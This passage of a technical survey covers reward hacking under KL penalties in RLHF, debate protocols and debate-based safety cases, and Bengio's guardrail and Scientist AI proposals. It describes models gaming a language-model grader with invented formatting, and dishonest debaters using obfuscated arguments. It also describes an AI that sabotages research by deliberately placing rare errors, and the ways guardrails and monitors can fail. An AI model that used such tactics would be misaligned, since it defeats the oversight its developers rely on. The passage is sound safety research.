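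### Reasoning models and the penalty

In training on mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and the reward is then much harder to exploit. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for such tasks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and the Kimi team as one that kept it for stability. Their own experiments suggest why practice differs. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using either a fixed rule or another language model to mark the answers, and measured its true accuracy:

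| Training | Rule as marker | Language model as marker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When the rule marked the answers, the penalty made almost no difference to this model but lowered a smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points. When the language model marked them, training without a penalty nearly destroyed this model's ability to solve the problems. In one run, the smaller model learned to fool the language model by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

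The last row of the table shows their alternative, which penalises the size of the gradient instead of keeping the policy near its starting point. This steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the network hardly change the reward. They argue that a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error, because true quality shouldn't jump between similar answers. On a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. The theory assumes that actions vary smoothly, which isn't true of text, and the method doesn't protect against a reward model that is wrong over a wide, flat region.

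Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, in which the developer regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. If training converges between resets, each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so i rounds lead to the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/i. In practice, the two procedures can still produce quite different models. In a summarisation task, resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and no fixed β matched them, though resets made no real difference for the largest Qwen model they tried. Longer training in each round seems to lead to flatter optima, where the reward model was also more accurate.

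Training indefinitely isn't safe even when the marker is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without a penalty until its score on a separate competition test peaked. They then continued from that point with several values of β, using the best model so far as the reference. With β from 0.001 to 0.1, the test score still fell, but later. With β = 1, it didn't fall, but it stopped improving. The reward on the training problems kept rising, so the model was learning habits that worked on those problems but not on others.

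The direction of the KL divergence is part of their explanation. Suppose the reference policy uses ten solution methods equally often and the new policy uses only one of them. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite. The usual penalty uses the first direction, so it does little to stop a model from forgetting methods. Huang and colleagues add a correct answer from the reference policy to each batch of attempts, which prevented the decline in their tests.

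### Clipped penalties and robust rewards

In practice, developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers by averaging the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). Rare answers can make this average very unstable, so many developers clip each logarithm to between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that a lower τ reduces the sampling error, but that the mismatch clipping creates in the objective doesn't disappear with more data.

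The example with the flawed answer shows how much clipping can change the optimum, even when it is only meant to stabilise training. With β = 2 and without clipping, the optimal policy gives that answer 13 per cent of the time. Setting τ to 4 limits the penalty to 8 each time the model gives the answer, which is less than the answer's reward of 10. The optimal policy then gives it 86 per cent of the time.

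Tang and colleagues also bound the harm from the reward model's errors by multiplying the typical (root-mean-square) error on its training data by a factor that measures how far the policy has moved from those data. If the flawed answer is worth 0, the typical error under the reference policy is only 0.32. At the unclipped optimum, the factor is about 4 for β = 2 and 30 for β = 1. For β = 1, the bound is therefore about 30 × 0.32, almost exactly the 9.6 by which the proxy overrates the policy. A reward model can look accurate on its own test data and still have large errors on the policy it produces.

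Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave out the explicit KL penalty and allow for errors in the reward instead. They assume that the true rewards of the answers to a prompt differ from the proxy by at most δ in total, and minimise the worst-case regret. If two answers have proxy scores of 1 and 0, the best policy always gives the higher-scoring answer when δ is 1, gives it 75 per cent of the time when δ is 2, and approaches an even split as δ grows further. The robust learner in the earlier two-state example mixed its actions for the same reason.

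In the experiments, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms that use no pessimism. Maximising the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case regret was too pessimistic and reached only 0.79.

These are peak values, and locating the peak requires the gold reward. Outside such experiments, a developer has to pay people to compare the model's answers at intervals during training. If a newer version wins only 48 per cent of comparisons against the previous one, it takes about 2,500 judgements for the difference from 50 per cent to reach two standard errors. The developer may therefore not notice a slow decline until well after the peak.

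## Debate: from an honest equilibrium to a trained model

Debate is a way to check answers that people can't judge on their own, such as a long proof or a large computer program. A second AI system looks for faults in the first one's answer, and the human judge only has to settle the point where the two end up disagreeing. The theorems about debate show that an honest strategy wins when both systems play well enough, but training may not produce networks that play that well.

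### The game and its first theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains the systems by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, and can later use the model's answers without running debates.

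In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins. The full case for either place would also cover prices, beaches and the weather, but the debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If both debaters are strong, each has already picked its best line, so the result is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

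Their theorem replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads the question q and all the statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

meaning that she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on to the end. With a single statement, this covers the questions whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies a proof. If the number of statements may grow with the length of the question, it covers every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

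Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a huge calculation. There are 172 primes below 1,024, of which 97 are below 512 and 75 above. Suppose Alice claims 173. She has to split her total between the two halves, so at least one of her two figures is wrong, and Bob points to it. She splits that figure in the same way, and after ten halvings they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add up a few figures and check that number. For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, of which there are about 10^30, the debate takes 100 halvings.

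Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the right count, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues also hoped, without a proof, that gradient descent would find approximate equilibria. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

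### Flaws that nobody can find

When people played the game, they found a dishonest strategy that the theorem had not revealed. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates about physics problems in which the dishonest side built a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both sides knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

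The standard illustration uses a number too large for anyone to factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but Alice claims it is. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be false. To identify it, Bob would have to factor the number, and a widely used encryption method relies on that being infeasible.

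Bob can only reply that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and all of them must hold, a judge who wants to be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion has to be about 99.99 per cent sure of each step. If only one step is flawed, checking one step at random finds the flaw once in 1,000 debates, and checking nearly all the steps is about as much work as reading the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power.

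*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a partial solution. Its protocols give the side with the correct answer a higher expected payoff even when both sides are limited to strategies that run within a stated time. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument, so they lose the shortcut that made the prime-counting debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

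Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the shortcut and change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for these.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
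4. They break up that subclaim in the same way, for a fixed number of rounds. The human judge settles the last one.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they do so in the other direction. The stakes grow each round. She also gets an initial reward for an answer that agrees with Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that his probability is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her expected gain is zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, and in that case he could have used her knowledge to improve his estimates.

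For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρe of being wrong. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all hold has ρ = 1,000, because one error in a random place makes each step wrong with probability 0.001 and the conclusion wrong for certain. If Alice can only find unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Instability therefore makes the method less useful without making it less safe. (The first version of the paper, from 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability and in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects both.)

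The main result about equilibria is that, under certain conditions, Alice's probability of answering correctly, averaged over the questions, is above 1 − 5ε. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 0.01, it guarantees that Alice is right more than 95 per cent of the time, but only if her arguments are unstable on at most about 2.4 questions in a million and contain subclaims she can't answer on at most about 2.4 in a million. Both players must also be within 2.4 millionths of the best payoff available to them, on a scale from −1 to 1, which nobody could verify for a neural network by watching its rewards. The theorem may well understate how robust the method is, but it provides no guarantee for a pair of models that are merely good at the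 game.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator, Bob, needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as each claim has few subclaims. Bob's size grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of 512 for three and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by gradient descent, but each step uses the true answers, so no one can carry it out. It therefore establishes that a suitable Bob exists but does not show that training will find him.

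### A debate that works on every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob would have had only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, so the protocol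 doesn't let her rely on such a narrow majority.

For other ways of combining subclaims, Li and colleagues replace the figure of 4 with a quantity ρ called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. Bob computes ρ by solving a linear program, whose solution also gives the probability with which he should pick each subclaim. His chance of picking a lie is at least 1/ρ in each round, so over d rounds he catches a dishonest Alice with probability at least ρ^(−d).

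With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so it takes about 3,100 debates to catch her with 95 per cent probability. Checking every subclaim would mean 99⁵ checks, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if asking questions is its only source of information about human judgement. When every step has a sensitivity of at least 4, a checker that is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least about 920 answers from the judge.

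This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee applies to each question separately, so there is no group of questions on which lying gives an advantage. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other player does. An honest Alice who can solve all her subclaims never loses, and Bob can follow his part without working out her strategy.

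The guarantee that an honest Alice never loses depends on a judge who never errs. Suppose the judge wrongly settles 1 per cent of final subclaims at random. In 3,100 debates, an honest Alice then loses about 31, and a dishonest one may lose only about 34. The developer needs about 43,000 debates for the gap to reach two standard errors, and has to know the judge's error rate very precisely. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, like the biased raters discussed earlier, repeating the debate does not help.

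Mathematical proofs are too sensitive for either protocol because every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and reserve debate for looser evidence, such as findings from many imperfect experiments.

### Asymptotic guarantees and a safety case

UK AISI has built a research programme on results like these. Its asymptotic guarantees are proofs that, given enough training time, network capacity and good human data, a process will produce a system that meets some specification. Developers would combine the proof with evidence that their own process has come close enough to the limit. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau presents this as a middle way between relying on tests alone, which can't cover every situation in advance, and fully proving a claim about a particular network, which seems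 out of reach.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what the whole argument would look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets everything. A developer would have to defend four claims:

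1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At every such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. In use, the share of mistakes stays below a slightly higher limit ε, because training continues.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The protocols are meant to establish the second claim, but they can't do so alone, because a theorem can only compare a debate with some other procedure. Buhl and colleagues choose an imaginary procedure that expands the full tree of possible arguments and counterarguments and puts each one to a human judge. They have to argue separately that this procedure would find the truth. It might not if people are systematically wrong about some subject, if an expert's knowledge comes from experience that nobody can turn into an argument, or if a debater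 uses one word in two senses in different parts of the tree.

They say that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. The first claim looks weakest, and it assumes, among other things, that training tries out the strategies that would earn high rewards. They cite a proof that computers can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table as evidence that a good equilibrium is reachable, but they note that debate isn't such a game.

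### What continued training can promise

The third and fourth claims rest on an idea of Paul Christiano's. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do much damage. A system that meets new kinds of question may do badly for a while, but if the developer keeps retraining it on them, it adapts before the losses add up. Buhl and colleagues express this as a bound. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system over T decisions is of order

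ρk√T.

Here ρ is the most that a single decision can lose (unrelated to the stability measure above), and k is the number of decisions between retraining rounds. The √T comes from online learning, where a learner that adjusts after every decision can keep its regret to order √T. If it adjusts only every k decisions, it may repeat a mistake up to k times before correcting it, which multiplies the bound by at most k.

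Suppose a bad decision costs at most £10 and the developer retrains after every 100 decisions. Leaving out the constant, the bound on the total loss is £1 million over a million decisions, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is £10 million, or 10 pence per decision. If a single decision can cost £1 billion, the bound over the first million decisions is £100 million per decision, and it doesn't limit how early the first disaster can happen.

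Debate also doesn't provide a perfect training objective. If a share ε′ of mistakes goes undetected, the bound becomes ρk√T + ρε′T. With ε′ = 0.001, the second term adds one penny per decision, which further training doesn't remove, and it grows as large as the first term after ten billion decisions.

The proof of the √T rate requires convex losses, for which every downhill path leads to the best answer. *low stakes alignment* concedes that little of interest can be proved for neural networks. The bound therefore serves as an analogy in the safety case, supported by the experience that networks usually adapt when developers retrain them. The analogy seems reasonable for a drifting mix of questions, but less so for a model that behaves differently when it can tell it is in training.

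### Where a thousand errors fall

An error rate of 0.001 means 1,000 errors in a million answers. Suppose 100 of those answers are critical, meaning that getting one wrong would do serious harm. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of wrong critical answers is 0.1. If they fall where they do the most damage, all 100 critical answers are wrong. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen answers would find about ten errors in either case, and would probably include at most one critical answer.

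Learning theory normally treats a model's failures as random draws from the data. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where its failures occur. A theorem about average error can't exclude this, because a system that always lies about one rare subject can have the same error rate as one that makes occasional random mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose it takes five within one run of 1,000 actions. If errors were random, a run would contain one on average, and about 0.4 per cent of runs would contain five or more. If the system placed its errors on purpose, the 1,000 errors in a million actions would be enough to put five in each of 200 runs. The company resets the data centre between runs so that the system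 can't build up to sabotage over a longer period, though copies of one model might still act alike without communicating.

They propose a stricter check for the final paper: the developer runs several debates on it and uses it only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently let a false paper through one time in ten, all six of six debates would let it through one time in a million. But if a certain kind of false paper fools the debaters every time, repeating the debate doesn't help.

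The protocol of Li and colleagues helps most here. Every wrong answer has at least a fixed chance of being exposed, whatever its subject, so a liar gains nothing by specialising. The guarantee still assumes that Bob plays his part properly on rare questions too, which are the ones a trained Bob has practised least.

### Average play and the last model

Even if a protocol has the right equilibrium, training two players against each other may not lead them to it. This can happen in a game as small as matching pennies, where Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the sides match, and Bob wins 1 from her if they differ. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

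Each player repeatedly adjusts the probability of showing heads in whatever direction would raise their expected payoff against the other's current strategy. If Alice shows heads a little too often, Bob moves towards tails. Tails then gives Alice a higher expected payoff, so she moves towards tails too, after which Bob moves back towards heads. They circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, because each step follows a direction that is already slightly out of date. If Alice starts at 60 per cent heads and Bob at 50, and each step is 0.025 times the slope of the player's payoff, one lap takes about 63 steps, and after about 330 steps one of them shows the same side every time.

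When two no-regret learners play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, their strategies averaged over all the steps do approach an equilibrium. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret against the best fixed strategy goes to zero. In matching pennies with steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the current strategies keep cycling, but a standard bound puts each player's average regret after 10,000 rounds at no more than 0.03. Neither could then gain more than 0.06 by exploiting the other's average strategy.

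A developer normally deploys the last model. If training stops when Alice shows heads 90 per cent of the time, an opponent who always shows tails wins an average of 0.8 per round from her. To get the average strategy, the developer would have to keep many versions from throughout training and pick one at random for each question. Averaging the networks' weights is not equivalent. Random selection still guarantees only average behaviour, so if one in 100 stored versions is dishonest, it will answer about one question in 100.

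Irving and colleagues foresaw the equivalent in debate. The models might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a version that starts lying again. This may not show up in the reward curve, because in a symmetric debate each side wins about half the time whether both are excellent or both are poor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging success by Alice's average payoff in their protocol, since a dishonest Alice can't get a high payoff against a good Bob. But she can get one against a Bob who has fallen behind, so the developer first has to know that Bob's training has succeeded. UK AISI's open problems include whether learning theory can detect that models are stuck at a local minimum.

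Reaching a Stackelberg equilibrium requires training in a particular order, with Bob learning a nearly perfect reply each time Alice changes. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are much easier to reach and more stable. Their argument is good but incomplete. If honesty is never worse than lying, the players have no incentive to cycle between strategies, but honesty can still tie with lying. When Alice is always honest, Bob loses however he plays, so he has no incentive to keep choosing subclaims properly. Once he becomes careless, Alice can win just as surely by lying, so she has no incentive to stay honest either.

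One remedy is not to train Bob. In this protocol he only solves a linear program and draws a random number, so a developer could write his part as fixed code if the linear program is small enough. Alice is then the only learner, which removes the problem of two moving targets. However, her incentive to be honest may be weak. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice wins every debate, but her best lie may win up to 99.9 per cent of them, so training may have to detect a difference of about 0.1 percentage points.

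### Learning what the judge will accept

All these protocols assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, questions arrive one at a time. The first debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge announces which answer the arguments support. The debaters have to work out from these verdicts which of several possible judges they face. They never see the true answers. A mistake means that the first debater proposed a wrong answer.

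Lechner and colleagues' first result concerns the second debater's objective. A perfect opponent beats the second debater every time, whatever it says, so if it only cares about its worst-case number of losses, every strategy is equally good, including agreeing with everything. They give an example with a single question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument leads to the correct verdict, and the other, weaker one lets the second debater decide the verdict. With probability 1/4, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. If the second debater then agrees, the first debater wins, has no reason to change, and gives the wrong answer in every round. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is therefore at least T/4. If the second debater instead counts only the losses it could have avoided, it always objects, and the expected number of mistakes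 is at most 1.5.

Counting avoidable losses isn't always enough. In another example, one special question has an unknown answer, and the answer to every other question is known to be 0. For each ordinary question, only one of two arguments guarantees the debater a win, and earlier rounds don't reveal which. Debaters who cooperate to avoid mistakes make at most one, on the special question, but adversarial debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can make as many as T/2.

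The example shows that the adversarial objective does not favour a debater that learns, which is a weaker conclusion than Lechner and colleagues' claim that learning in such cases is impossible for adversarial debaters. On ordinary questions, the first debater has to guess the argument and loses half the time. A debater that also guesses whenever the special question comes up does no worse in the worst case, so it counts as optimal even if that question comes up T times. A debater that remembers the first verdict makes only one mistake on the special question, but it also counts as optimal. Ordinary training might still find the debater that learns.

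The cooperative result is also limited because its debaters are algorithms designed to reduce mistakes. Developers pit models against each other because they can't assume the models have that aim, and a second model that cooperates with a dishonest first one provides no check. Lechner and colleagues reasonably suggest cooperative training as a neglected option, but the proposal needs an explanation of what would make the models cooperate in finding the truth.

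Their results on faulty verdicts apply even to cooperative debaters. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, there are problems on which every learner makes on the order of dk mistakes. A randomised method makes at most 16dk mistakes in expectation on any problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to about k + √(kL) + L mistakes, ignoring constants, where L is the equivalent of d in that setting.

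Suppose d and L are both 10, and 100 of 10,000 labels or verdicts are wrong. The ordinary learner makes roughly 140 mistakes, or 1.4 per cent, which is close to the 1 per cent error rate of its labels. The debaters may make on the order of 1,000, or 10 per cent, and a longer run with the same share of wrong verdicts doesn't lower that rate. A true label shows directly whether the learner was right, while a verdict shows only whether a particular exchange of arguments succeeded. One false verdict can therefore discredit the right answer and lead to several further mistakes.

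These are worst-case problems, and real judges may be easier to learn from. But in their safety case, Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out in training, and on these problems the errors don't. The experimental results available when they wrote were mixed. Debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't, such as a text the judges hadn't read, but not when both had much the same information. Most of the experiments also used short debates in which the debaters did little to break claims into subclaims, so they hardly tested the part of the method that the theorems depend on.

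## Guarantees that improve with computing power

Developers hope that debate and several other safety methods will become more reliable with more computing power. In debate, they can use that power to run each debate for longer or to train the debaters for longer. The case for such methods starts from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that, in the long run, general methods that use more computation have tended to beat methods built on human insight. If AI systems keep growing more capable with computing power, a safety method that relies on a fixed amount of human effort will fall behind, while one that improves with computing power may keep up.

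The objection is that more computation only brings a system closer to its target, whatever that is. Let Q be a system's estimate of the chance that an action does harm, P the probability that a perfect reasoner would give on the same data, and p the true probability. Then

|Q − p| ≤ |Q − P| + |P − p|,

and with fixed data, more computation shrinks only the first term on the right. Suppose P is 2 per cent and p is 30 per cent. However much computation goes into estimating P, the estimate ends up about 28 percentage points too low. Extra computation can even make things worse, as when a language model trains past the peak of its true quality. The case for methods that scale therefore holds only where the limit is good.

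### An upper limit on the chance of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have looked for an upper limit on p that a guardrail, a program that blocks risky actions, could compute. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' risk estimates could hide that member's warning. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's, but relying on it alone could let an implausible theory block every action, so the guardrail also takes each theory's posterior probability into account.

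For independent observations, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk, and reports that theory's predicted risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1 per cent and predicts a 50 per cent risk, while its rival has 99 per cent and predicts 1 per cent. The products are 0.005 and 0.0099, so the guardrail reports a risk of 1 per cent. It switches to 50 per cent once the true theory's posterior passes about 2 per cent. Since the posterior concentrates on the truth, the reported risk stays high enough after some number of observations, but the theorem doesn't give that number.

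An agent's actions change what it observes, so its observations depend on each other and the posterior may never converge on the true theory. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The proof uses the reciprocal of this posterior, which doesn't rise on average and so has a probability of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ.

The guardrail can therefore keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all more probable ones, and use the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every time, including the first day.

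This guarantee makes the system more cautious. If the true theory's prior is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1 per cent, α has to be below 1 in 100,000, so a theory with a posterior of 1 in 100,000 can block an action. More data may not rule out such a theory, because the theory can make the same predictions as the true one about everything except the harm. The designer also has to guess how low the true theory's prior might be.

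Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so it prevented explosions but the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the theories' estimates and has no such guarantee. The permitted risk per action must also be small, since a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

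Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories on the list are that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. The learner then becomes almost certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often. A forum critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, treats this assumption, and the requirement that the theories form a countable list, as the next problems to solve. Exact posteriors also usually take too much computing power to calculate, and an agent might learn to exploit the errors in an approximation.

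### The Scientist AI predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal, the Scientist AI. Its central part is a predictor that has no goals of its own and answers questions posed in ordinary language with probabilities meant to approximate the posterior.

The predictor learns from a fixed set of n records, D. Each record is either a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a note that somebody made a claim. If someone writes in a leaflet that a compound cures malaria, the record shows only that they wrote it. Whether the compound works is a separate variable, and the predictor has to infer its probability. Bengio and colleagues hope that this separation stops the predictor from imitating people's claims and goals.

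For a question y in context x, the target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

where P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short programs. The training objective J must be zero when the predictor equals this posterior and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the posterior directly, so the idea is to train the predictor by removing inconsistencies. If it gives A a probability of 0.6, B given A 0.7, and both together 0.5, at least one figure is wrong, because 0.6 × 0.7 is 0.42. The paper states what J has to achieve but doesn't supply a finished version, and it reports no experiments. At run time, the predictor can also average over several possible explanations, so extra computation can improve an answer after training.

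For each answer, a guardrail compares the predictor's log-odds of a specified harm if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a set threshold. For example, if releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by 0.69. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer, and one with a threshold of 1 would release it.

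### Safety in the limit

According to a simple limit result in Appendix A of the paper, the predictor approaches the posterior with enough training, so the guardrail's decisions approach those it would make with the exact posterior. If a system with the exact posterior would be safe over its whole deployment, the trained system is safe in the limit.

That last condition is a substantial assumption, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and these increases add up. Each answer would easily pass the check, but together they would raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to check or assume safety over the whole deployment.

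The predictor is also assumed to converge, and only on questions drawn from normal use. The share of questions with large errors goes to zero, but at any point in training those errors may fall on the rare questions that matter most. The guardrail's threshold causes a smaller problem. If the exact posterior for an answer is at the threshold, the guardrail should withhold the answer, but it will release it if the predictor's estimates are always slightly too low, however close they get to the exact value.

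### Every step on the way

The limit result does not rule out that the predictor is dangerous at some point before it converges. The paper's main theorem is meant to cover every training step. In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with withholding every answer.

The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when training starts from random settings, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. Then, at every step,

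probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is 10^(−12) and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The bound holds because the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too. The only hard part is showing that C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training ignores the consequences of predictions. No training signal may favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers, and developers may not choose between saved versions based on how they performed after release. Developers can follow this rule, though its formal version is hard to test and permits some kinds of steering. In one example, forecasts influence a marker that moves left or right along a line. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can steer the marker to 0, though it can't steer it to +5 from both sides.

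Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a manipulative chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They call this figure illustrative, and it is doubtful that the errors are independent. A neural network applies what it has learned to many similar inputs, so one fault, such as rating all flattery as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1 in 1,000 predictors in a band has that fault, R is at least 0.001.

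Untrained predictors may be a problem too. If a predictor gives every event a 50 per cent chance, no answer raises its estimate of the risk, so its guardrail withholds nothing. If the guardrail is all that restrains the chatbot, most predictors in that band could be dangerous, and R would be close to 1. A refined theorem in Appendix B treats each band separately, which removes this problem once training has left the band.

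Even a tiny R gives little assurance without a limit on C. If R is 10^(−20,000) but training produces the fault about flattery once in 1,000 runs, C must be at least 10^19,997. Bengio and colleagues reply that training isn't directed towards dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would be accidental. But training can favour a consistent pattern of errors without rewarding the harm it causes. The game-playing agent in an earlier section learned to run past the coin, although nothing rewarded it for missing it. Random policies with the same training score would rarely be so consistent.

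Experiments could refute the assumptions more easily than confirm them. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors, and testing whether features that affect training, such as gradients, also predict danger. Even if 300 independent training runs produced no dangerous predictor, and the tests could recognise every dangerous one, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of a run producing one would still be about 1 per cent. They offer the limit result as a fallback for readers who doubt the assumption about C.

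### Hazards outside the guarantee

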